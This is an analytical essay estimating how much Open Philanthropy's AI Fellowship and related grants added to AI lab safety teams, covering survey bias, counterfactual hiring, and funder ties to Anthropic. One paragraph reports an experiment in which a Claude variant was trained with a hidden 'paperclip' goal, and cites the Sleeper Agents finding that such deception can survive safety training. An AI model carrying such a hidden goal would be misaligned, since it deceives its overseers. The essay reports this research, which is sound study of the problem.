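The published figures show how many people valued the organizations, not what the funding added. For example, Open Philanthropy lists five grants to 80,000 Hours from 2020 to 2023, totaling about $11.4 million, including nearly $5.5 million for marketing. Without that marketing, some of the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours might never have heard of it, but others probably would have, since it is older than Open Philanthropy. The figures don't separate these two groups or show whether the funding had started by the time the organization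 influenced someone.

University groups are an even harder case, because a group may need little money to have a big effect on a few members. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the total impact of all local and university groups in the 2020 survey. Perhaps those groups were better than others, or their universities had more students who were likely to end up in the field.

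### Who took part

Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. A group that recommends its own former members for a survey is likely to do well in it. This probably inflated the figures for university groups and conferences more than the figure for Open Philanthropy.

Other surveys show how much results can depend on who is surveyed. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which reached a much wider group in the movement, 37.1% said the 80,000 Hours website was among the things that had most affected their ability to have a positive impact. In the same survey, 32.1% said this of GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly help people in poor countries and does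 not appear in Bergal's table. The questions differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but each survey's results clearly favour whatever its respondents had in common.

Bergal also points out that the funder's role in running the survey may have primed people to think of things it paid for. Respondents may also have wanted to please the funder, since many of them worked for organizations that depended on its money or might one day apply for a grant. In 2020, at least, they knew it could see their names. These pressures should push both the 4% and the 60% up.

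A more basic problem is that both surveys asked people who were already in the field or seemed to be on their way into it. Rose calls the 2020 data primarily "success stories," with very little about people who started on this path and left it. An AI fellow who went into capabilities research would probably not have been invited, nor would someone who spent a career grant on six months of study and then went back to their old job. So the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy could be the successes among 20 grants or 500.

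The surveys also miss some successes. The people choosing respondents might not have known about a former fellow who worked on a lab's safety team but had no ties to effective altruism, however much the fellowship had helped. Such omissions were probably more common for AI fellows than for career grant recipients, because career grant applicants had to show an existing interest in catastrophic risks.

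### What people remember

A monthly stipend is much less memorable than a conversation or a retreat, even if it pays for years of research. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, for example, told Bergal that he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub. In its report on the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy raised the possibility that people generally overestimate how much particular events mattered in their lives. If so, answers to the open question about top influences will tend to favour events over money.

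People probably forget some kinds of funding more easily than others. A career grant that lets someone quit a job is memorable, and Marius Hobbhahn clearly remembered what his personal grant had meant to him. An AI Fellowship that replaced a department's stipend might be easier to forget. A university research grant is probably the easiest to overlook, because the student deals with a professor rather than the funder. The surveys therefore probably understate the effect of university grants the most.

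### How out of date the results are

Bergal advises against treating the 2023 figures as a guide to what influences people now. She thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. This should make effective altruism conferences less important and specialized training more so. For instance, only six respondents named MATS, which was still new in the years the survey mainly covered and has since trained many more people.

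Timing also limits what the survey can show about the AI Fellowship. Several fellows from the last two classes were still working on their PhDs in 2023, so even if they took part, most of them could not yet have said whether the fellowship had helped them get a job at a lab.

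## How many would have reached the labs without the money?

The AI Fellowship probably added only a few people to lab safety teams, and may have added none. It is the only one of the three kinds of funding whose effect can be even roughly estimated, because Open Philanthropy published both the number of fellows and the cost. The estimate depends mainly on how many fellows would have joined a safety team anyway, which outsiders can only guess.

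Without the award, would a fellow still have done a PhD, worked on safety, joined a lab safety team, and joined it as soon? It helps to guess at each of these separately, because the award could have changed one without changing the others. For example, a student might have done a PhD anyway but on a different topic, or reached the same job a year later.

### Would they have done a PhD?

Almost all of the 41 fellows would have started a PhD without the money. Thirty-five had already begun theirs when Open Philanthropy chose them. Collin Burns, one of the other six, had a place at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy announced his award.

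The money could still have helped fellows finish their PhDs. The US National Science Foundation runs a similar program, the Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 students from the 1995 to 2005 rounds who either won the fellowship or received an honourable mention, which brings recognition but no money. After the two groups were matched on their backgrounds, winners were 2.5 percentage points more likely to complete a PhD. The same effect on 41 AI fellows would mean about one extra doctorate. Labs also sometimes hire fellows before they finish, as when Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI within three years of his award.

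Most of the fellows could probably have found other support. In 2018, 36% of science and engineering graduate students in the United States worked as research assistants and 21% as teaching assistants, according to a federal survey that Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite. A National Science Foundation fellowship was worth $138,000 in 2021. At least eight of the AI fellows had money from another named funder during their PhDs. Five shared an award with the Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation supported Ethan Perez and Jesse Mu, and Cassidy Laidlaw had a Defense Department fellowship. This money may not have covered the whole degree.

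### Would they have worked on safety?

The award is more likely to have changed what fellows worked on, by freeing them from teaching and from their advisers' grants. One National Science Foundation fellow told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that the award left extra time "to focus on developing my research interests and not on being a teaching assistant."

AI fellows may well have had the same experience, but a brief search in October 2026 found none who had said publicly what they would have done without the award. Mu comes closest, crediting the fellowship on his homepage with supporting his PhD, but he doesn't say what would have been different without it.

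The fellows' research gives some indirect evidence. Perez, Aditi Raghunathan and Felix Berkenkamp all kept working on much the same problems after Open Philanthropy chose them, so the award doesn't seem to have turned them towards safety. It might have kept them in the field if they would otherwise have had to take on an adviser's unrelated project.

The 2021 class shows how much the answer could vary between fellows. Tan Zhi-Xuan, at MIT, was already studying how a machine could infer people's goals and values, which is close to the reward learning on Open Philanthropy's list of topics. Meena Jagadeesan, at Berkeley, worked on the incentives that automated decisions create. One of her advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, already had over $1 million from Open Philanthropy to pay students to work on robustness and related topics, so she may have had a way into safety research without a fellowship.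 Jared Quincy Davis, at Stanford, wanted to apply AI to a wider range of complex systems, partly to speed up technological progress. Moving into safety later would be a change of direction for him, and the fellowship did not require it.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues also found that winners were more likely than honourable mentions to write papers with their advisers. They had wondered whether outside money would separate students from their advisers, but it seems to have brought them closer. If AI fellows behaved the same way, their advisers probably still had a lot of influence over their topics.

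### Would they have joined a lab?

Most people who finish a PhD in AI go into industry. In the United States and Canada, the share was 65% in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field. Its yearly counts for 2020 to 2024, when many of the fellows would have been looking for jobs, add up to 1,194 graduates who went into industry out of 1,692, or 71%. The share for 2024 falls to about 63% if the total also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

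The share is a little lower across computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey behind these figures, follows 63 departments over time. Of their new PhDs with known jobs, 60.4% went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*.

So about 29 of the 41 fellows would have gone into industry if they had done so at the same rate as other AI graduates. A fellow's job at a technology company is therefore not by itself evidence that the fellowship made a difference. But industry also includes banks, chip makers, start-ups and product teams, and lab safety teams are a very small part of it.

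Suppose 71% of the fellows were headed for industry anyway. For 5% of all fellows to have joined a safety team without the award, about one in 14 of those headed for industry would have had to choose one. For 15%, about one in five would have had to. Even one in 14 seems high for a typical AI graduate, but most of the fellows were at universities where labs recruit, at least nine had already spent time at a company, and all had told Open Philanthropy that they were interested in the long-term effects of AI. For the 2022 class, many of whom were already committed to alignment, one in five is quite plausible.

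A fellowship can also keep people out of industry. In the National Science Foundation program, winners were 5.7 percentage points more likely than honourable mentions to take a postdoc as their first job, and 4.3 points more likely to take any academic research post. Graddy-Reed and colleagues would count this as a success, since the program is partly meant to train academic scientists. But if the AI Fellowship had the same effect, it may have kept one or two people at a university who would otherwise have joined a lab.

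### Would they have joined as soon?

The award might have brought some fellows to a lab earlier, since a student with no teaching duties may finish sooner. But up to five years of guaranteed support also makes it easier to stay in a PhD. The career grant recipients who said the money had sped up their progress were mostly moving between jobs or fields. They could start as soon as the grant arrived, whereas a PhD student has to finish or quit before joining a lab.

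If eight fellows joined safety teams and each arrived six months early, the labs gained four years of work. The whole program cost about $8.71 million, or $2.2 million for each of those years. This is a poor return if the aim was only to get people into labs, so the case for the fellowship as a route to lab jobs holds only if it redirected at least a few people.

### The estimate

The number of people the program added to lab safety teams is:

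extra hires = number funded × (joining rate with funding − joining rate without it)

Under the loose reading, at least four of the 41 fellows, or about 10%, joined a safety team. If 5% would have joined anyway, the fellowship added two of the four, at a cost of about $4.5 million each. Under the strict reading, at least two joined, which is the number we would expect without the fellowship at the same 5% rate. Both counts could rise because 33 fellows have not yet been traced.

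The table shows how the result changes with the number who joined and the share who would have joined anyway. Only the first row uses a real count. The second row's count is illustrative, and the third row assumes that one in three of the untraced fellows also joined safety teams.

| Fellows who joined | If 5% would have joined anyway | If 15% would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 41 | 2.0 extra, $4.5 million each | none (2.2 fewer than expected) |
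| 8 of 41 | 6.0 extra, $1.5 million each | 1.9 extra, $4.7 million each |
| 15 of 41 | 13.0 extra, $0.7 million each | 8.9 extra, $1.0 million each |

Because only four people are known to have joined lab safety teams, a result below zero more likely means that the count is incomplete or that 15% is too high. It could also mean that the fellowship kept people out of those teams, perhaps by keeping them in universities.

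The cost figures count all of the program's spending as the cost of its lab hires. But fellows also did several years of research, and some became professors or went to nonprofits. If any of that was worth funding, the real cost of adding someone to a safety team is lower than these figures.

Eight of 41 is 19.5%, but in a group this small, a program whose true joining rate was somewhat higher or lower could easily have produced the same eight. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 10% to 34%. If 15% would have joined anyway, the program's effect could be anywhere from about two fewer hires to eight more. If 5% would have, the range is from about two to 12 more.

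Tracing the other 33 fellows would show how many joined the labs, but not how many would have joined without the award. Each five-percentage-point change in the share who would have joined anyway changes the count by about two people. That share probably differed a lot between classes. For example, if 30% of the 2022 class and 10% of everyone else would have joined anyway, the average across all fellows would be 15%.

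There is no obvious comparison group for estimating how many fellows would have reached the labs without the money. AI graduates as a whole are much less interested in safety than the fellows were. Alumni of the Center for Human-Compatible AI are more similar to the fellows, and 14% of those with listed careers went to lab safety teams. But Open Philanthropy funded their centre too, so comparing them with the fellows would only show how two uses of its money differed.

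### Comparing fellows with runners-up

The best feasible test would compare the last few people Open Philanthropy chose each year with the first few it turned down. If the choice between them was close, the two groups should have been about equally likely to join a lab without the award, and a large gap between their later careers would be fairly good evidence that the award caused it. The fellowship was so selective (397 people applied in 2021) that the runners-up were probably excellent.

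Comparing fellows with runners-up would require Open Philanthropy's rankings, or at least a list of finalists, because its class announcements name only the fellows. Someone would then need to check that the two groups had similar publications, advisers, internships and earlier interest in safety, and trace both groups in the same way. Fellows are easier to find, so a quick search would miss more runners-up than fellows who had joined labs and make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

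Some runners-up probably received Open Philanthropy's money by another route, such as a career grant or a funded research group. Comparing them with fellows would show what the fellowship added to Open Philanthropy's other funding, but would miss part of the money's overall effect. Interviews could establish how each runner-up supported themselves and whether they changed topic to get the money.

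The person who apparently declined or gave up a place in 2021 would also be a useful comparison, since Open Philanthropy judged them good enough but they received little or none of the money. However, they may have had a better offer, and one career would be weak evidence.

The main weakness of the test is its small sample. Suppose six of 41 good runners-up joined safety teams, compared with eight of the fellows. The difference is about five percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 points in the runners-up's favour to 21 in the fellows'. A study would need about 900 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 15% and 20%. This test would probably detect only a very large effect, such as 42% of fellows joining compared with 15% of runners-up.

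Comparing fellows with runners-up could reveal more about their research topics than about their jobs. Each person has only one first job but may publish ten papers during a PhD, so a shift towards safety research would be easier to see in the papers. If both groups published equally often on safety, the award probably didn't change many fellows' research direction.

### What other funders found

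Larger programs in other sciences have allowed this kind of comparison. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a cut-off, so luck largely determined which applicants near the cut-off won.

The narrow winners did much better afterwards. 26% of them later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the first grant. Years later, 28% of them were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

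But the winners did not publish more or receive more citations. Bol and his co-authors think that reviewers gave the winners credit for having won before, or that the grant gave them time to write better proposals. Also, 59% of winners applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of narrow losers. This difference explains about a third to a half of the gap in later grants. Most of the losers who didn't apply had neither left academia nor moved abroad.

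*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) studied people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. Winning a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. It raised the chance of a major independent grant, which usually marks the point where a scientist runs her own lab, by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

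The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren had already studied the NIH's postdoctoral awards by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off. They found that winners published 20% more over the next five years, according to Heggeness and colleagues. They found a gain of only about 7% from the NIH's standard grants to established scientists.

Heggeness and colleagues question whether a cut-off comparison works for the postdoctoral awards. After outside reviewers scored the applications, NIH staff could pass over an application with a good score or fund one with a worse score to suit an institute's priorities. People just above and below the line might therefore differ in ways the staff could see but the economists could not. The economists instead compared winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. A study of the AI Fellowship would face the same problem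 if Open Philanthropy's staff chose among finalists partly on judgments they never recorded as scores.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that young medical researchers who won Russian grants published no more articles and received no more citations than rejected applicants. Combining these results with those from four other countries showed a small benefit, but the paper attributes it to scientists who already published often and would have kept improving anyway.

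The table's last column applies each result to 41 people, as if the award had changed their chance of joining a safety team by the same amount.

| Study | Award | Outcome | Effect | Same effect on 41 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graddy-Reed and colleagues | US PhD fellowship | Academic research post | +4.3 points | 1.8 |
| Heggeness and colleagues | US postdoctoral fellowship | Major independent grant | +2.6 to 4.6 points | 1.1 to 1.9 |
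| Bol and colleagues | Dutch early-career grant | Full professorship | +9 points | 3.7 |

These figures suggest one to four extra hires, at $2.4 million to $8.2 million each. Without other information about the AI Fellowship, three might be a sensible central guess, but the outcomes here are all academic, and lab hiring works differently.

### Do these results apply to the AI fellows?

A grant probably helps a career more in academia than in a lab. Universities and later funders treat grants as achievements in themselves, while a safety team hires people to run experiments and can look at their code and papers. If the Dutch winners got ahead without doing measurably better research, an employer that looks mainly at the research would have had no reason to prefer them.

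PhD students may gain more than established researchers, because they have more to learn. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that fellowship winners published more and were cited more. But the effect was weaker for the top performers, and an earlier study of life science students found that the benefit came mainly from those who had published nothing before. Many of the AI fellows already had strong publication records, and some had won best paper awards, so they were the kind of students a fellowship seems to help least.

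However, none of these programs tried to attract people to a small, unfamiliar field. The Dutch winners were already committed to their subjects. An award that introduced a machine learning student to safety researchers could have changed her career in a way these studies didn't measure. Such introductions would have been most valuable in the early classes, when few fellows were working on alignment.

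The Dutch results also raise the possibility that rejection does harm. A comparison with runners-up measures the gap between winning and losing, and part of that gap may come from losers giving up. Open Philanthropy turned down about 1,100 applications in the first four rounds. If one rejection in 100, an invented rate, put someone off safety research who would otherwise have joined a lab, the program lost 11 people, more than it gained in most of the scenarios above. Applying might equally have drawn some people in, since a good application required thinking about the long-term effects of AI. But a full account of the fellowship's effect would include the people it rejected.

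### When a lab has a limited number of posts

Even an accurate count of extra hires can overstate what the field gained, because some of those hires take posts that other people would have filled. Suppose the fellowship added six people to safety teams with a fixed number of posts, and the labs would have filled five of those six posts anyway. The fellowship then accounts for only one more filled post. If two of the five people displaced take safety jobs elsewhere that would have stayed empty, the field gains three people instead of six, and the cost per added person rises from $1.5 million to $2.9 million.

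If good candidates are scarce, the labs might have filled only one of the six posts without the fellowship. The field then gains at least five people, even if the one candidate displaced by a fellow leaves it.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* supports the second picture. Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have the skills the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Some organizations struggle to fill a post at all, especially a senior one. When they can fill it, the best candidate is often significantly better than the next best, so a hire can add to a lab's work even if someone else would have filled the post. If each of the five displaced runners-up in the first example would have done 60% as much as the person hired, the labs gain the equivalent of three people's work, two from the better hires and one from the extra post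 filled.

But 80,000 Hours is describing the field in general, and the gap should be smaller at frontier labs because they pay more. A lab may also hire every candidate who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts, in which case a fellow displaces nobody, at least until the budget runs out.

Displacement was probably less of a problem when the early fellows were looking for jobs than it is now, because fewer people had any training in safety research. It should also matter less for people who become team leaders, since experienced candidates remain hard to find.

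### The fellowship and the size of the field

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Open Philanthropy's first seven fellows, chosen in 2018, would have been a noticeable addition to the field if they had all gone into safety. By 2025, six extra people were about 0.6% of the field, and two were 0.2%. Their share of lab safety staff would be higher, since the thousand also includes people in policy and at nonprofits.

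Training has grown even faster. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that help people enter the field, estimate that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. That is nearly 50 times as many research fellows as the AI Fellowship had in five years, and more than four times the number of new AI PhDs in Stanford HAI's count for 2024. Many of these programs last only months, so each probably does less for a participant than a PhD fellowship could. But if they raised each research fellow's chance of joining a lab safety team by one percentage point, they would add 20 people a year.

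80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot, the nonprofit whose course may have started Alexandra Souly's move into AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken its courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of these people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for the AI Fellowship, because the 10% is an assumption. BlueDot also seems to count jobs generously, since 1,000 people would be most of the field as 80,000 Hours measured it in 2025.

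Headcounts may understate the fellowship's importance if a few people do much more than the rest, as 80,000 Hours thinks is true of the field. Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic and helped start several lines of research, could be one of those people. His lab career would do more than any other fellow's to justify the program, and if the fellowship brought him into safety, that alone might justify the $8.71 million. But he was already doing related research when he won the award and had other funding, so he is also one of the fellows most likely to have had the same career without it.

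## Should a charity pay to train researchers whom AI companies then hire?

Charitable funding for this training was easier to justify when Open Philanthropy chose its AI fellows than it is now. The 2021 funding round in which Moskovitz invested raised $124 million for Anthropic, according to Forbes India. By October 2026 the company had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which draws on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A company that rich could pay to train its own researchers. But each lab has an incentive to leave the training to someone else, so a charity's money can still bring in people who would otherwise have done different work.

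### What safety researchers can do inside a lab

Some experiments need a model that only its developer can retrain. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was working in 2023 on a version of Claude, the company's model, with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him that it might disappear easily, and the only way to find out was to run the experiment. *Sleeper Agents*, which Ethan Perez and Jesse Mu helped write, later showed that this general kind of deception can survive standard training. An outsider could have tried something similar on a smaller public model, but the result might not have held for the models people were about to use.

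This advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier labs with access like an employee's, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The UK AI Security Institute, where Alexandra Souly works, already tests models before release. If outsiders can study the newest models, a charity can support researchers who study them without working for the company that profits. Even then, outsiders could probably only report a fault, while a safety team can help change how the company trains the model.

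It is harder to show that safety researchers change a lab's larger decisions. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A researcher might persuade the company to fix a model before release, but probably not to give up that plan.

Open Philanthropy once had a much stronger position at OpenAI than any new employee would. It gave the company $30 million in March 2017, and Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the few organizations working towards transformative AI to be essential for making safety research possible, especially if industry became more important than universities. It also hoped its involvement would improve career options for people who wanted to do this research.

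Moskovitz nevertheless fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a *New York Times* article that *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length. If a board seat and $30 million did not keep the company on a course its donor liked, a few junior researchers are unlikely to. They could still do useful research there, which is a better reason to supply safety teams with researchers than influence over the company.

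### Subsidies and credibility

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The AI Fellowship's total cost of $8.71 million is about 1/15,000 of what the company had on hand a month before the IPO. If labs want more people with this training, it is fair to ask why they don't pay for it.

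One reason for a charity to pay is that AI companies can't make the people they train stay. Researchers can leave for a university or a competitor, as Collin Burns did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Each lab would therefore rather hire people whom someone else has trained, so together they may train too few. Labs also compete for trained people, so much of the subsidy probably goes to researchers' salaries rather than company profits. The case for charitable funding is stronger for a PhD than for a few months of retraining, which a lab could provide on the job.

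A student paid by a charity is also freer to study a problem that embarrasses the labs, or to decide against working for one.

Hiring respected safety researchers may make a company look responsible while it races to build more powerful models. Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would raise the legitimacy of safety research, but the partnership could also make OpenAI seem more legitimate. Soon after the grant, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was presenting ordinary AI research as a way to reach safe superintelligence. He thought this would divert attention and money from organizations working directly on the problem, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

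The fellowships and career grants probably did little to improve AI companies' reputations, because few people outside the field know who paid for whose PhD. A well-known safety team could do more for a company's reputation, but that reputation would be much the same if the company had hired its second-choice candidates instead.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* would judge this kind of funding by the incentives people face afterwards. The commenter considers it harmful if it mostly moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good if their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Training people for lab jobs would seem to fail this test, because the test classifies jobs by employer. However, a researcher at Anthropic who publishes evidence that safety training can fail is also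 helping others understand what is happening.

### The ratio argument

Some people who train for safety research will end up in capabilities research. Another commenter on the same essay argued that this matters less than it seems, because safety is more neglected. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training program adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the trainees went into capabilities. The commenter invented these figures to illustrate the point and called the 50% split very pessimistic.

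The arithmetic is right, but almost any program would pass this test. The ratio improves whenever more than one trainee in 11 goes into safety. A program that sent 900 of its 1,000 trainees into capabilities research would still lower the ratio slightly, to 9.9:1.

Capabilities research also grows in absolute terms, which could leave less time to prepare. The table assumes that dangerous AI is ten years away and that doubling the number of capabilities researchers would halve that time. A researcher-year is one researcher's work for a year.

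| Where 1,000 trainees go | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Ratio | Years left | Safety researcher-years before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10:1 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to each | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7:1 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 900 to capabilities, 100 to safety | 10,900 | 1,100 | 9.9:1 | 9.2 | 10,100 |

With an even split, the world loses about six months and gains 43% more safety research, which looks like a good trade. With the 900:100 split, it loses ten months and gains only 1% more.

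On these assumptions, the ratio measures how much safety research people finish in time. It is a poor guide if calendar time itself matters. Governments may need those months to pass laws, and adding people can't speed up some research because each experiment depends on the last. On the other hand, progress in AI also depends on computing power, so 5% more researchers would probably speed it up by less than 5%. The labs could also have filled many of the capabilities jobs with other people, and if so, the program did less harm than the table implies.

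The work trainees go on to do therefore matters more than the ratio. The commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, about 35 alumni worked on safety for each one working on capabilities. Someone apparently from MATS later replied that the ratio among employed alumni was only 8 to 1, based on data that followed them over time. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the jobs, or more alumni may move into capabilities research later in their careers.

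A ratio of 8:1 is still far better than an even split, but it may not apply to the AI Fellowship. MATS selects people for safety research, while Open Philanthropy also chose fellows with other interests, such as Aidan Gomez, who was already doing capabilities research.

Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. One commenter thinks that some alignment research should count as capabilities research, because it makes today's models behave well enough to sell without solving alignment for much more powerful ones. Samuel Bowman's project on human feedback is hard to classify because better feedback can make a model safer but also makes it a better product.

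A more serious objection in the comments is that early work to draw attention to AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the harm from creating three labs could outweigh the good done by all the safety researchers. Others replied that anyone who blames that early work for the labs should also credit it with the field's early warnings, and that without it the world might have faced the same risks less prepared. One of them still thought the overall effect could plausibly have been negative. Fellowships today could hardly have such a large effect, since AI companies no longer need anyone to interest investors in advanced AI.

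### Would new lab hires do more good elsewhere?

Asya Bergal, who makes capacity building grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks that many of the people now joining large safety employers would do more good by helping to bring others into the field. She includes the next few people who would be hired by Anthropic's safety teams, Redwood Research, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations. She thinks many of them could start a capacity building organization or be among the first employees of one.

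She mainly argues that a researcher who gets an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles her own contribution. This depends heavily on whether the friend would have joined anyway. Suppose an organizer spends a year recruiting and ten people join, each for ten years. If nine of them would have joined anyway, the organizer has added ten years of research by giving up one of her own. If all ten would have joined a month later, she has added only ten months, and would have done better to spend the year on research.

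Bergal acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare technical safety work with capacity building, and she has a reason to favour capacity building because her team funds it. In 2021 she split her time between the two, then chose capacity building because she thought it was several times more effective. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since.

She asked several people for their reactions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know how many of these hires could do what she described, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little capacity building, but wanted researchers to do more of it alongside their research. Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin also agreed with her, but they work for the same funder.

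Greenblatt's suggestion seems most useful for lab employees, because some of them already do both. Hubinger mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS and encouraged him to start Apollo Research. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, credits Chris Olah, his mentor at Anthropic, with helping him discover that interpretability suited him. A lab that hires a researcher can therefore add to the supply of safety researchers elsewhere.

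Some commenters thought that recruiting beginners could soon be pointless. One guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. Another replied that many newcomers do useful work within a year. If the first commenter is partly right, long fellowships lose the most value, since a student who began a five-year PhD in 2026 would finish in 2031.

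Bergal's argument means that even a grantmaker at the funder would not treat a job on Anthropic's safety team as the best result for everyone who could get one. It doesn't imply that a charity should stop training people for labs, because recruiting is only worthwhile if some recruits do the research.

### The funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had close early ties to the people who now run Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei was one of its scientific advisers when he joined the panel that reviewed applications for a round of Future of Life Institute research grants, which Open Philanthropy helped fund.

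When it announced the OpenAI grant in March 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best organizations to work with. It did not say which advisers, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano helped recommend their own employer.

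Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff who investigate grants still have to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves an award. By August 2025, they also had to keep a list of relatives, close friends, former employers and other possible conflicts, according to the organization's summary of its rules. For a serious conflict, they might have to hand the decision to an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation.

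Open Philanthropy chose all five classes of AI fellows after it stopped publishing these ties, and it started the early-career program later still. The public therefore can't tell whether an investigator knew a recipient, or the recipient's adviser, before making an award. In such a small field, investigators probably did fairly often. They can know applicants without favouring them, and the internal rules may have worked well, but outsiders can't check.

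The best-documented move from the funder to a lab is Karnofsky's. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. He was already married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Open Philanthropy had chosen its last AI fellows nearly three years earlier, so his move is not evidence that anyone made those awards to help Anthropic.

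Moskovitz's financial link to Anthropic dates from 2021. He later served as a board observer, able to attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest," as she told Forbes India. Their spokesman would not tell *The New York Times* which nonprofit it was, although Moskovitz had said two months earlier that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the stake could be as much as 0.8% of the company. That would be worth about $12 billion at the price of the November share sale. The couple no longer profit personally, but they have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

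Bass (2026), a Substack writer, called in September for a congressional investigation of these links. He argued that METR can't assess Anthropic independently because METR's funding depends on the value of Anthropic's shares. Protos reported the charge without checking it, and added that METR says it takes no money from AI labs, though the labs do give it free use of their models. Alexander Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving.

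Bass was writing about evaluators and journalists, but the same suspicion could apply to training, since the donors' foundation would benefit if their grants supplied Anthropic with good researchers. That motive is unlikely for the AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy chose Perez and Alex Tamkin in 2020, before Anthropic existed. It chose another 16 fellows in 2021 and 2022, but a handful of hires would not visibly change the value of Anthropic's shares. It is more plausible that staff sometimes preferred people they knew or agreed with, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether they did.

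Moskovitz has also criticised the company, telling *The New York Times* that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

Coefficient Giving may soon have closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the November price. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and should be one of the two main channels for the new money from AI companies, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If it uses that money to train researchers for Anthropic, the complaint that charity subsidises the company will be weaker, because the company's owners will be paying, but Coefficient Giving will also be less independent of the labs.

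### Has one funder narrowed the field?

Coefficient Giving spent nearly six times as much on AI safety in 2025 as the next largest philanthropic funder, so its preferences could easily shape what people study. Bass describes Anthropic and the organizations around it as an "ideological monoculture" whose members move from one employer to another.

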